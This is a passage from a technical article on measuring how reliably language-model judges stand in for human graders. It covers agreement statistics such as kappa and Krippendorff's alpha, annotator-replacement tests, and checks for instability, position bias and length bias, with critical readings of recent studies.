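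Rare criteria also distort averages of κ. If all 20 answers in a sample meet a criterion and the judge passes all of them, raw agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and κ is 0/0. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports κ as 0 in such cases, which makes perfect agreement look like chance agreement and lowers any average that includes it. It is better to mark the value as undefined and print the counts, as Rao and Callison-Burch recommend.

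Grading several criteria on the same answer also affects the error bars. If the judge misreads an answer, it may get several criteria wrong at once, so 2,000 verdicts on 200 answers contain less information than 2,000 verdicts on separate answers would. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, with replacement, and recomputing the statistic each time. The evaluator should resample whole answers with all their criteria, because resampling single verdicts usually makes the interval too narrow.

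### Scores on a scale and more than two raters

Ordinary κ treats every mismatch alike. If an expert gives an essay 5 out of 5, a judge that gives it 4 loses as much as one that gives it 1. Weighted κ sets a penalty for each pair of scores and compares the total penalty with the one expected by chance:

weighted κ = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance)

The sums run over all combinations of the two raters' scores, and w is the penalty for each combination. With linear weights, the penalty is 1 for a one-point difference and 4 for a four-point difference. With quadratic weights, the penalties are 1 and 16. The choice of weights changes the result, so a report of weighted κ needs to name them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses linear weights for its ordered verdicts, because confusing neighbouring categories is less serious than confusing those at opposite ends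 of the scale.

For more than two raters, evaluators can use Krippendorff's alpha (α), which also copes with missing labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. As with weighted κ, the evaluator decides how much each difference counts. "Nominal" alpha treats all differences alike, and "ordinal" alpha penalises larger gaps between ranks more. In the 200-answer example, α is 0.60, which is almost the same as κ but not identical, because α pools the raters' pass rates while κ keeps them separate.

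Evaluators also use Fleiss' kappa for pass/fail labels from several raters, but it requires the same number of labels for every answer. Rao and Callison-Burch show that α exceeds Fleiss' kappa by (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (number of answers × number of raters). With three raters, 100 answers and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the difference is about 0.001, so reporting both adds little.

A multi-rater statistic such as α can be high even if the judge's verdicts are poor, as long as the human raters agree with each other. If five people and one judge label every answer, the judge takes part in only 5 of the 15 pairs of ratings for each answer. It is safer to use α for the people alone and measure the judge against them separately.

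*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) shows that graders can look much more or less reliable on the same dataset depending on the statistic. The best models matched human ratings exactly on 79% of items. Across the models, κ against the human ratings was between 0.34 and 0.44, nominal alpha between 0.35 and 0.42, ordinal alpha between 0.49 and 0.60, and Spearman's ρ between 0.50 and 0.62. The higher ordinal values suggest that many of the mismatched ratings were close to the human ones.

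Correlations don't detect a constant offset between two sets of scores. A judge that marks every exam two points below the experts has a perfect Pearson and Spearman correlation with them, but it would fail students whom the experts narrowly passed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore uses correlations to check whether the judge ranks answers as the experts do, mean absolute error to measure how many points it is off on average, and κ to measure agreement on who passes. It measures the experts' own consistency with the intraclass correlation, which gives the reliability of one reviewer's points and of the average of several reviewers' points.

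Some researchers interpret α using a rule from content analysis. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which scores how hard it is to verify misinformation written by language models, treats an α of 0.800 or above as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.800 as tentative. Such a rule at least stops researchers from picking a threshold after seeing the result. But α varies with the base rate much as κ does. For the judge in the example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.47 when 180 answers are correct.

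### A reported gap of 34 to 41 points

Norman and colleagues measured how far κ falls below raw agreement in practice. They tested 21 model judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs in March and April 2026, including tests of repeatability and position bias. They used RewardBench, whose items each pair a preferred response with a rejected one, as well as MT-Bench and JudgeBench. They set the judges' temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, and suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it. These models might do better when they reason first.

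| Benchmark | Comparisons | Raw agreement | κ | Gap in points (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 34–41 (38.6) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 8–39 (23.7) |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 6–21 (10.2) |

The paper calls the gap "kappa deflation". It equals (1 − pₒ) × pₑ / (1 − pₑ), so any judge that makes mistakes has one as long as some agreement would occur by chance. The paper emphasises that all 21 judges show the gap, but that was certain in advance. Its claim about the size of the gap on MT-Bench is more interesting, but doesn't hold up well.

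Anyone who has pₒ and κ can recover the chance agreement behind them:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest κ on MT-Bench, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 0.849. These two figures imply a chance agreement of 0.69. But Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced between "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", and put chance agreement at about one third, which would make κ 0.77. If ties are left out and the labels split evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.50 and κ is 0.70. With only two options, chance agreement would reach 0.69 if the judge and the people each chose the same option, say A, in about 80% of comparisons.

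The most likely explanation is that the two columns cover different comparisons. The study excludes ties from raw agreement, but for κ the paper states only that it compares each judge with "the human label set". If κ includes ties and chance agreement is one third, a κ of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted.

JudgeBench has a similar anomaly. Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with the labels slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6, 0.964 against 0.956, but its κ is lower, 0.841 against 0.875. The implied chance agreement is 0.77 for Gemini and 0.65 for Claude, which is too large a difference for two judges that both match nearly all the labels on the same items. Assuming the labels split evenly, the figures would fit if Gemini declared a tie on about 5% of items and Claude on about 2%, and if κ counted those ties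 as errors while raw agreement left them out. This is an inference, because Norman and colleagues mention excluding only items that the human label marks as ties. They plan to release every verdict, which would settle the question.

They attribute the larger gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels, which they believe raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. In the 200-answer example, chance agreement is 0.50 when half of the answers are correct and 0.77 when 90% are. The gap is small on RewardBench largely because the judges make fewer mistakes there. The gap also depends on the judge. On JudgeBench, it ranges from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 39 for Mixtral 8x22B.

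Norman and colleagues are still right that raw agreement alone overstates a judge's ability, and κ is a better headline figure if the counts accompany it. But a like-for-like comparison on MT-Bench roughly halves the gap between raw agreement and κ. With balanced labels, the gap would be about 15 to 21 points without ties and 16 to 21 with them. On that assumption, a judge advertised at "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a κ of about 0.70 on the non-tied comparisons that the percentage covers, and about 0.5 when ties are included.

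## Deciding whether a judge can stand in for a human

A judge's rate of agreement with experts means little unless we also know how often the experts agree with one another, which evaluators call the human ceiling. A judge that agrees with experts 75% of the time is good if the experts agree with one another 76% of the time, but poor if they agree 95% of the time.

A simple model shows how much the ceiling matters. Suppose every answer has a correct pass/fail label, and experts make mistakes independently and equally often. If each expert is right with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 95% then implies that each expert is right on 97% of answers. A judge that agrees with such experts 75% of the time is right on only 76%, so it makes about nine times as many mistakes. If the experts agree with each other 76% of the time, each is right on 86% of answers,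 and a judge that agrees with them 75% of the time is right on 85%.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a judge can exceed it. In the second case, a judge that was always right would agree with an expert 86% of the time, ten percentage points more often than two experts agree with each other.

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of realistic work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI also trained an experimental model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50%, the model agreed with the experts 16 points more often than chance, and the experts agreed with one another 21 points more often, so the model's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller. Publishing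 both figures lets readers see this gap, but they still need a rule for deciding whether it is small enough.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a rule. They compare the judge with each annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the reference:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each answer, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out.
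2. Compute ρᶠ, the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and ρʰ, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. The margin ε allows the judge to be somewhat worse because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, then correct the p-values for the number of tests.
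5. Compute the winning rate ω, the share of annotators for whom the judge passes. The judge may replace a human annotator if ω is at least 0.5.

For scores on a scale, the distance from the other annotators' scores takes the place of matching labels.

Suppose three experts, A, B and C, labelled the 200 answers in the earlier example, and the majority vote on each answer became its reference label. The experts were unanimous on 150 answers and split two to one on the other 50. The judge's label differs from the reference label on 20 answers in each group, or 40 in total.

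Now leave out A. If A and the judge gave the same label, or if B and C disagree with each other, the result is a tie. A wins only when all three experts agree against the judge, which happens on 20 answers. The judge wins only when it agrees with B and C against A, which happens on 4. The same count for each expert gives:

| Expert left out | Expert wins | Judge wins | Ties | ρʰ − ρᶠ | p-value at ε = 0.1 | p-value at ε = 0.2 |
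|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 176 | 0.08 | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 170 | 0.05 | 0.034 | below 0.001 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 164 | 0.02 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

The p-values come from a paired t-test. For A at ε = 0.1, the difference of 0.08 is only 0.02 below the margin, and its standard error is 0.024, so t is −0.84.

The correction, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, limits the expected share of false wins to 5% even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here. With three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. At ε = 0.1, only the comparison with C is significant, so ω is 1/3 and the judge fails. Without the correction, the comparison with B (p = 0.034) would also have been significant, and the judge would have passed with an ω of 2/3. At ε = 0.2, the judge beats all three experts and ω is 1.

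The outcome therefore depends on the choice of ε. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They suggest a larger ε for experts because experts are more reliable and replacing them saves more money. The judge in the example passes if A, B and C are experts and fails if they are crowd workers, even though the labels are identical. But the test can be very lenient. If three experts agreed on all 200 answers and the judge contradicted them on 30, it would still pass at ε = 0.2.

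Calderon and colleagues accept any value of the margin ε that the researcher can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the possible reasons. Where a wrong verdict can do harm, those consequences seem a better basis for choosing ε than the annotators' fees. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every judge passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05, so a report that a judge passed is uninformative unless it gives ε.

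They ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one type of prompt. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items and two annotators agreed on 66%. The MT-Bench sample had only about two annotators per item, so the reference was usually a single person who often disagreed with everyone else. The test has little power when annotators are this inconsistent. A fail therefore means the data do not justify replacing the annotators with the judge, but the judge may still be as good as they are.

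The number of answers matters for the same reason. The paper recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 answers, but judges typically needed 100 to 150 answers to pass at ε = 0.1.

To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average ρᶠ over the annotators. In the example this average is 0.90, but it is inflated because most of the 200 comparisons are ties. Skewed labels make the problem worse. In SummEval, 89% of the majority ratings for factual consistency were the top score of 5. Mistral 7B, a small open model, also gave mostly 5s and averaged 0.87 on this criterion, while the other models averaged around 0.45. Yet the correlation between Mistral's ratings and the human ratings across the whole dataset was only 0.12. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would pass the test. The paper's remedy is to give more weight to answers with rare majority labels.

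### Panels that change from answer to answer

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the answers in the sample. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The older test could not have been used on 11 of the 20 datasets in the study.

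The new test needs at least three human labels per answer, from any annotators. It resamples the answers, as in the bootstrap, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. The test repeats this procedure several hundred times.

The judge passes if the mixed panel is "non-inferior", which means that its agreement is not lower by more than a set margin. If Rₕ is the alpha of the human panel and Rₘ that of the mixed panel, then for panels of three the default condition is

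Rₘ − Rₕ + 0.1 × (1 − Rₕ) > 0

and it must hold in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The margin allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.80, the mixed panel may fall to 0.78, and if the human alpha is 0.30, it may fall to 0.23.

The judge in the 200-answer example fails this test. If about half of the experts' labels are passes, the experts' alpha is about 0.67, so the mixed panel's alpha must exceed 0.63, but it is only about 0.60. If chance agreement stays the same, the default margin allows the judge to disagree with a person at most 15% more often than two people disagree with each other. The judge disagrees with an expert on 21.7% of answers and two experts disagree on 16.7%, so the judge disagrees 30% more often. For the grader in *GDPval*, the figures are 34% and 29%, or 17% more often, which is close enough to the limit that rounding could change the result.

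Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which the correct labels were known. With 100 answers, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and with 200 answers it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. At equal rates of false acceptance, it accepted more of the good judges than the alternative annotator test did.

They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on real text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which told the model to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The abstract's "about half" refers to the 95 combinations (47%) in which a judge passed with at least one of up to five prompting techniques. Giving a judge several attempts makes it more likely to pass by luck, so 47% is probably too optimistic for someone who chooses a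 prompt in advance. With the best single technique, a majority vote over three prompts, judges passed in 41%.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. Judges that passed with 300 answers would typically have passed with about 110.

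The margin is widest where people agree least, so a bad judge can pass there. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their datasets, mostly of preferences between generated images, videos or voices, fall below this level, so passing on them is almost no evidence of a judge's quality.

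### Correlation first, then agreement

In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), Han, Titericz and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA had 54 models compare answers with a reference answer and mark each as wrong, partly right or right. Three trained annotators also marked all 1,994 answers, which came from six question-answering datasets.

The first step keeps judges whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 of the 54 met this bar. Since correlation misses a constant offset, the second step uses κ. It averages the judge's κ with each of the three people and expresses the result as a z-score:

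z = (judge's κ − mean κ between people) / standard deviation of κ between people

A judge counts as "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and 23 judges met that criterion. Another 4 scored above 1, and the paper calls them "super-consistent". It places both groups, 27 judges in total, in the top tier, but warns that the super-consistent judges may oversimplify difficult cases.

The standard deviation in this formula comes from only three values, one for each pair of annotators. It measures how much the pairs differ, not how uncertain the judge's κ is, so z is not a significance test. The published scores also don't match the stated human κ of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a κ of 0.798, which is slightly lower and should make z negative, but its published z is +0.61. According to the paper, the human average varies with the judge in the group, which suggests that it includes the people's agreement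 with the judge. If so, a judge that often disagrees with people lowers the human average it is compared against.

Half of the judges reached the top tier, but the task was comparatively easy. The judges had a reference answer to compare with, and the annotators agreed closely. The result supports using a model to check short factual answers against a reference, but it is weak evidence for using one to judge open-ended work.

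### Whose answers the judge has to grade

A judge may substitute well for a human on one kind of answer and poorly on another, even within the same benchmark. *BenGER* tested its judges on 45 solutions to German law cases, including 15 written by models. Five reviewers graded the solutions without knowing who wrote them, and each solution received three reviews. Each case's creator also graded its solutions.

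Human grading was noisy. On average, the highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average. These figures aren't directly comparable, but if grades follow a normal distribution with that spread, a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from the average of the other three. By that standard, the judge did at least as well as another reviewer would have.

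*BenGER* then applied a version of the alternative annotator test designed for cases with a single trusted expert. The test uses the case creator's grade as the reference and compares the judge's distance from it with each reviewer's. GPT-5.4-mini passed on the human-written solutions (ω = 0.60) and failed on the model-written ones (ω = 0.00). The paper calls its margin of 0.20 the stricter choice, but a larger margin makes the test easier, so the judge failed on the model-written solutions under the more lenient setting.

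The failure matters because the benchmark ranks models, so the judge has to grade the kind of answer it failed on. But the evidence for the failure is weak. The 15 model-written solutions got three reviews each, and a reviewer graded nine of them on average, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. With so few, a judge would have to win almost every comparison to reach significance. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on model-written solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76, but the 95% interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The evidence for the pass is no stronger, since *BenGER* gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for the main judge's ω and calls the result a promising direction. All six judges in the study did worse on model-written solutions, which makes a real difference more plausible, although they all graded the same solutions and were compared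 with the same few reviewers.

### Matching people and being right

All of these tests measure how closely a judge resembles a group of people, and the people may be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test for pass/fail labels always returns the annotators' majority vote. In the 200-answer example, the judge contradicts a unanimous panel 20 times. If the experts had overlooked an error in all 20 answers, the judge would be right every time but still lose those comparisons. If the judge and the experts overlook the same error, the answer counts in the judge's favour or as a tie. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect such shared errors either.

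A weak panel of annotators also makes the tests easier for a judge to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately recruit poor annotators to make a judge look good, and they ask researchers to publish the annotators' qualifications and how much they agree with one another. But high agreement doesn't prove competence, because annotators who share a misconception will also agree.

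The best reply to this objection is that resemblance and accuracy often go together in practice. Omar and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that each have human labels and an independent correct label. People were right 94% of the time on average. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, 8 passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people are very good at naming the object in a photograph, so the check is weak evidence about tasks such as reviewing a long proof, where people may miss most of the errors.

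If correct answers are available, evaluators should use them as the reference. The alternative annotator test can then be run with ε set to 0 to measure how many of the people the judge outperforms. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people, so its ω is at most 1/3.

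Questions of taste or offence may have no correct answer beyond what people think, so it matters which people the judge resembles. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test against the whole pool of annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators, whose views the pooled result had averaged out.

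Even a justified pass on either annotator test only supports using a judge in place of one annotator, but a team that adopts a judge usually replaces the whole panel. If three experts are each right 86% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 95% of the time. A judge that is right 86% of the time is a fair substitute for any one of them, but replacing the panel with it nearly triples the error rate. Running the judge three times won't make up the difference if it repeats the same mistakes.

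## Testing a judge for instability and bias

A judge that agrees with experts on a labelled sample may still change its verdict when someone adds a blank line to an answer. Agreement figures don't show this, because the sample contains each answer in only one form. Evaluators test for it by altering the input and checking whether the verdict changes when, and only when, it should. Most of these tests need few human labels, because they compare the judge's verdicts with each other.

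### Six changes to the input

| What the tester changes | What a sound judge does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives the same verdict again | Random variation |
| The order of two answers | Picks the same answer in its new place | Position bias |
| Layout, such as blank lines or indentation | Gives the same verdict | Sensitivity to appearance |
| Wording, but not meaning | Gives the same verdict | Sensitivity to style |
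| Length, but not substance | Gives the same verdict | Length bias, also called verbosity bias |
| Content, so that a correct answer becomes wrong or the reverse | Reverses its verdict | Failure to notice substance |

The last test is essential. A judge that passes every answer would do perfectly on the tests of repetition, layout, wording and length.

The unchanged repeat is the baseline for the other tests. Suppose the judge in the 200-answer example changes 10 verdicts when it sees the same answers again, and 24 when the answers have extra blank lines. Then only about 14 of the 24 changes are due to the layout. The direction of the changes also matters. If 20 of the 24 verdicts went from pass to fail, the judge penalises blank lines, and a system that adds them will lose points. If 12 went each way, the average score stays the same, but individual verdicts are less reliable.

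Rewriting an answer can also change its quality. A shortened proof may lack a step, and a lengthened one may contain a new error, so a changed verdict may be correct. Someone has to check the rewritten answers before counting a changed verdict as an error by the judge.

### Repeating the same input

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each with the same prompts and settings, and measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. On MT-Bench it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

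Increasing the number of runs, up to ten, did not significantly change alpha. This is expected because alpha describes how much single runs differ, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. However, taking a majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on SummaC from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen.

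A simpler way to make a judge repeatable is to switch off random sampling. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this, accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. They conclude that switching off sampling lowers accuracy, but it is safer to conclude that it had little effect and gave up the gain from voting.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repeats on far fewer tasks. For each of 29 questions, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the question. The instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate across questions was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29.

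Yagubyan then drew smaller numbers of runs from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. The number of runs needed for a closer match depended heavily on the question:

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable questions (under 10% of verdicts differ) | 1 | 3 |
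| 15 unstable questions (10% or more differ) | 15 | More than 50 |

The abstract implies that 15 runs are enough to reach 95% on the unstable questions, but the results show only 90%. The figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, since Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the changes.

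At temperature 0, the share of differing verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning had a larger effect, changing the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Evaluators therefore need to repeat these tests whenever they edit the prompt.

A stable majority can still be wrong. The judge in the 200-answer example makes 40 mistakes. Suppose it makes 25 of them in every run, and the other 15 come from 50 answers on which it is wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote over three runs reduces the expected number of mistakes to about 36, and a vote over 11 runs to about 29. More runs cannot reduce it below 25. If the judge gets an answer wrong in most runs, voting makes that mistake more likely, and nearly certain with enough runs.

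In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two judge models repeated their own scores consistently but agreed poorly with people. Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of 300 answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen), even though the nine human raters agreed closely with one another. All the answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so these correlations may not hold for better answers.

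### Swapping the order of a pair

When a judge sees every pair in both orders, evaluators can compute two figures. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict after the swap. Position bias is the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Order can change a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is 0. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. On 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times, and on the other 20 it picks whichever answer comes first, so the flip rate is 20%. The first position wins 120 of 200 comparisons, which gives a position bias of 0.10. If the judge instead picked the first position both times on 10 of those 20 pairs and the second position both times on the other 10, the bias would be 0 but the flip rate would still be 20%.

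In tests by Norman and colleagues, some highly repeatable judges also had high position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias among them (0.192), and on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also highly repeatable (0.977), but its position bias was only 0.038. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, with caching disabled so that the provider doesn't return a stored reply. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, they recommend confirming that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

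The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. Swap test results on easy material may therefore be a poor guide to a judge's stability on hard material.

The published figures are not fully consistent. Without ties, the flip rate must be at least twice the position bias, as in the example above. Llama 3.3 70B has a position bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench, so its flip rate should be at least 0.114, but the published rate is 0.077. The two tests may have covered different comparisons. Ties may also have lowered the first position's share of wins, in which case the formula would give a nonzero bias even if order had no effect. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by publishing separate counts of first-position wins, second-position wins and ties.

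### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues built an open-source tool that automates most of these tests for judges that grade single answers. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers from a benchmark. For example, it paraphrased them or reversed their content so that the correct label flipped.
2. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each rewritten answer deserved its intended label.
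3. A person accepted, edited or rejected the result.
4. The judges graded the accepted answers, and the tool counted how often they gave the expected label.

They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks, and no judge was dependable on all of them. Persuade contains school essays scored from 1 to 6, HarmBench tests for harmful content, FORTRESS covers threats to national security and public safety, and AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks for AI agents. On AgentHarm, they replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned.

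The AgentHarm tests used whole transcripts of an agent's work. One model planned the edits and another made them, so that a transcript either broke the rubric or satisfied it. Each version had 16 transcripts:

| Judge | Satisfies the rubric: judged correctly | Breaks the rubric: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.75% (15) | 87.5% (14) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.75% (15) | 87.5% (14) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.75% (15) | 68.75% (11) |
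| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% (12) | 87.5% (14) |

Claude missed more violations than the others, and Gemini raised more false alarms, although Youden's J is about 0.63 for both. But Claude's results on transcripts with and without violations differ by only four transcripts. If its true accuracy were the same on both kinds, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six.

Producing the violations was also difficult. A person had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to break the rubric, but only 2 of the 16 meant to satisfy it. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety restrictions in GPT-4o, the model that altered the transcripts. Evaluators who use a model to write harmful test cases are likely to have similar trouble.

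The other three benchmarks had about ten answers per test, so a single answer could move a judge's result by about 10 points. These are the averages over the four judges:

| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input repeated | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Three layout changes | 35%, 53%, 40% | 62%, 55%, 50% | 73%, 83%, 80% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer answer | 43% | 77% | 65% |
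| Shorter answer | 48% | – | 73% |
| Reversed content | – | 63% | 50% |

The repeated-input row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in formatting do more damage than changes in wording. On Persuade, the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of unaltered essays, so their low results after layout changes are little evidence about the effect of layout. The HarmBench results do fit the conclusion, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more harm than any layout change. The tool scores each verdict against an expected label, so a judge that misgrades the original and repeats the mistake on the altered copy fails the test even though its verdict never changed. A better measure of stability would compare the judge's verdict on each altered copy with its verdict on the original.

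The reversed answers on FORTRESS are more worrying, since the judges gave the expected label only half the time. There are too few items to estimate how often the judges fail, but the result is a reason to run a larger test. The tool is more useful than these first results, because anyone can run it on their own judge with several hundred answers.

### Separating several biases with a regression

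Altered answers test one suspected bias at a time. A regression can estimate several at once from grades that people and judges have already given, as Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) of UK AISI show in *Skewed Score*. Their model assumes that a continuous value φ lies behind every score. If two models wrote the answers, the value for score i is

φᵢ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model)

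where "model" is +1 for an answer from model A and −1 for one from model B. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β₀ is the average level across graders and models.
- β₁ is a grader's leniency, or how far its scores lie above or below that average.
- β₂ is half the difference between the two models' answers.
- β₃ captures how a particular grader treats a particular model, beyond what general leniency and the models' quality explain.

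The regression also estimates cutpoints c that turn φ into a score from 1 to 10. The log-odds of a score of j or lower are cⱼ − φᵢ, so a higher φ makes high scores more likely. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient instead of a single estimate.

One of their examples concerns a researcher who suspects that her judge favours answers from its own model family. She adds a second judge from the other family and keeps her own grades for comparison. Invented averages, in ordinary points, show how the regression would separate the effects:

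| Grader | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Judge from family B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Human expert | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The overall average is 6.5, so β₀ is 6.5. Model A's answers average one point more than model B's, so β₂ is +0.5 for model A and −0.5 for model B. Both judges are half a point stricter than average, so β₁ is −0.5 for each. From these effects alone, we would expect judge A to give model A 6.5 points and model B 5.5. It actually gives 7 and 5, so β₃ is +0.5 for its own family and −0.5 for the other. For judge B, β₃ is −0.5 for model A and +0.5 for model B, and for the human it is zero. Without the human row, we would know that the judges disagree about the models, but not which of them is biased.

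In the paper's version, judge A's coefficient was higher for model A than for model B, but the two ranges partly overlapped. Dubois and colleagues say a firm conclusion would require more data. All their data are simulated, so their examples show how the method works but are not evidence that real judges favour models from their own family.

The regression can also show why agreement is low. In another simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially once the researcher removed each grader's leniency from the predictions. Most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently stricter than others. An evaluator can correct for that constant difference, but not for random disagreement.

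Length bias is harder to test this way, because longer answers may deserve their higher scores. The regression should therefore include a term for whether length affects the judge's scores more than the human scores. Norman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. Length bias may have become less of a problem, but they used only one pairwise prompt and warn against generalising.

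### Shared errors between judges

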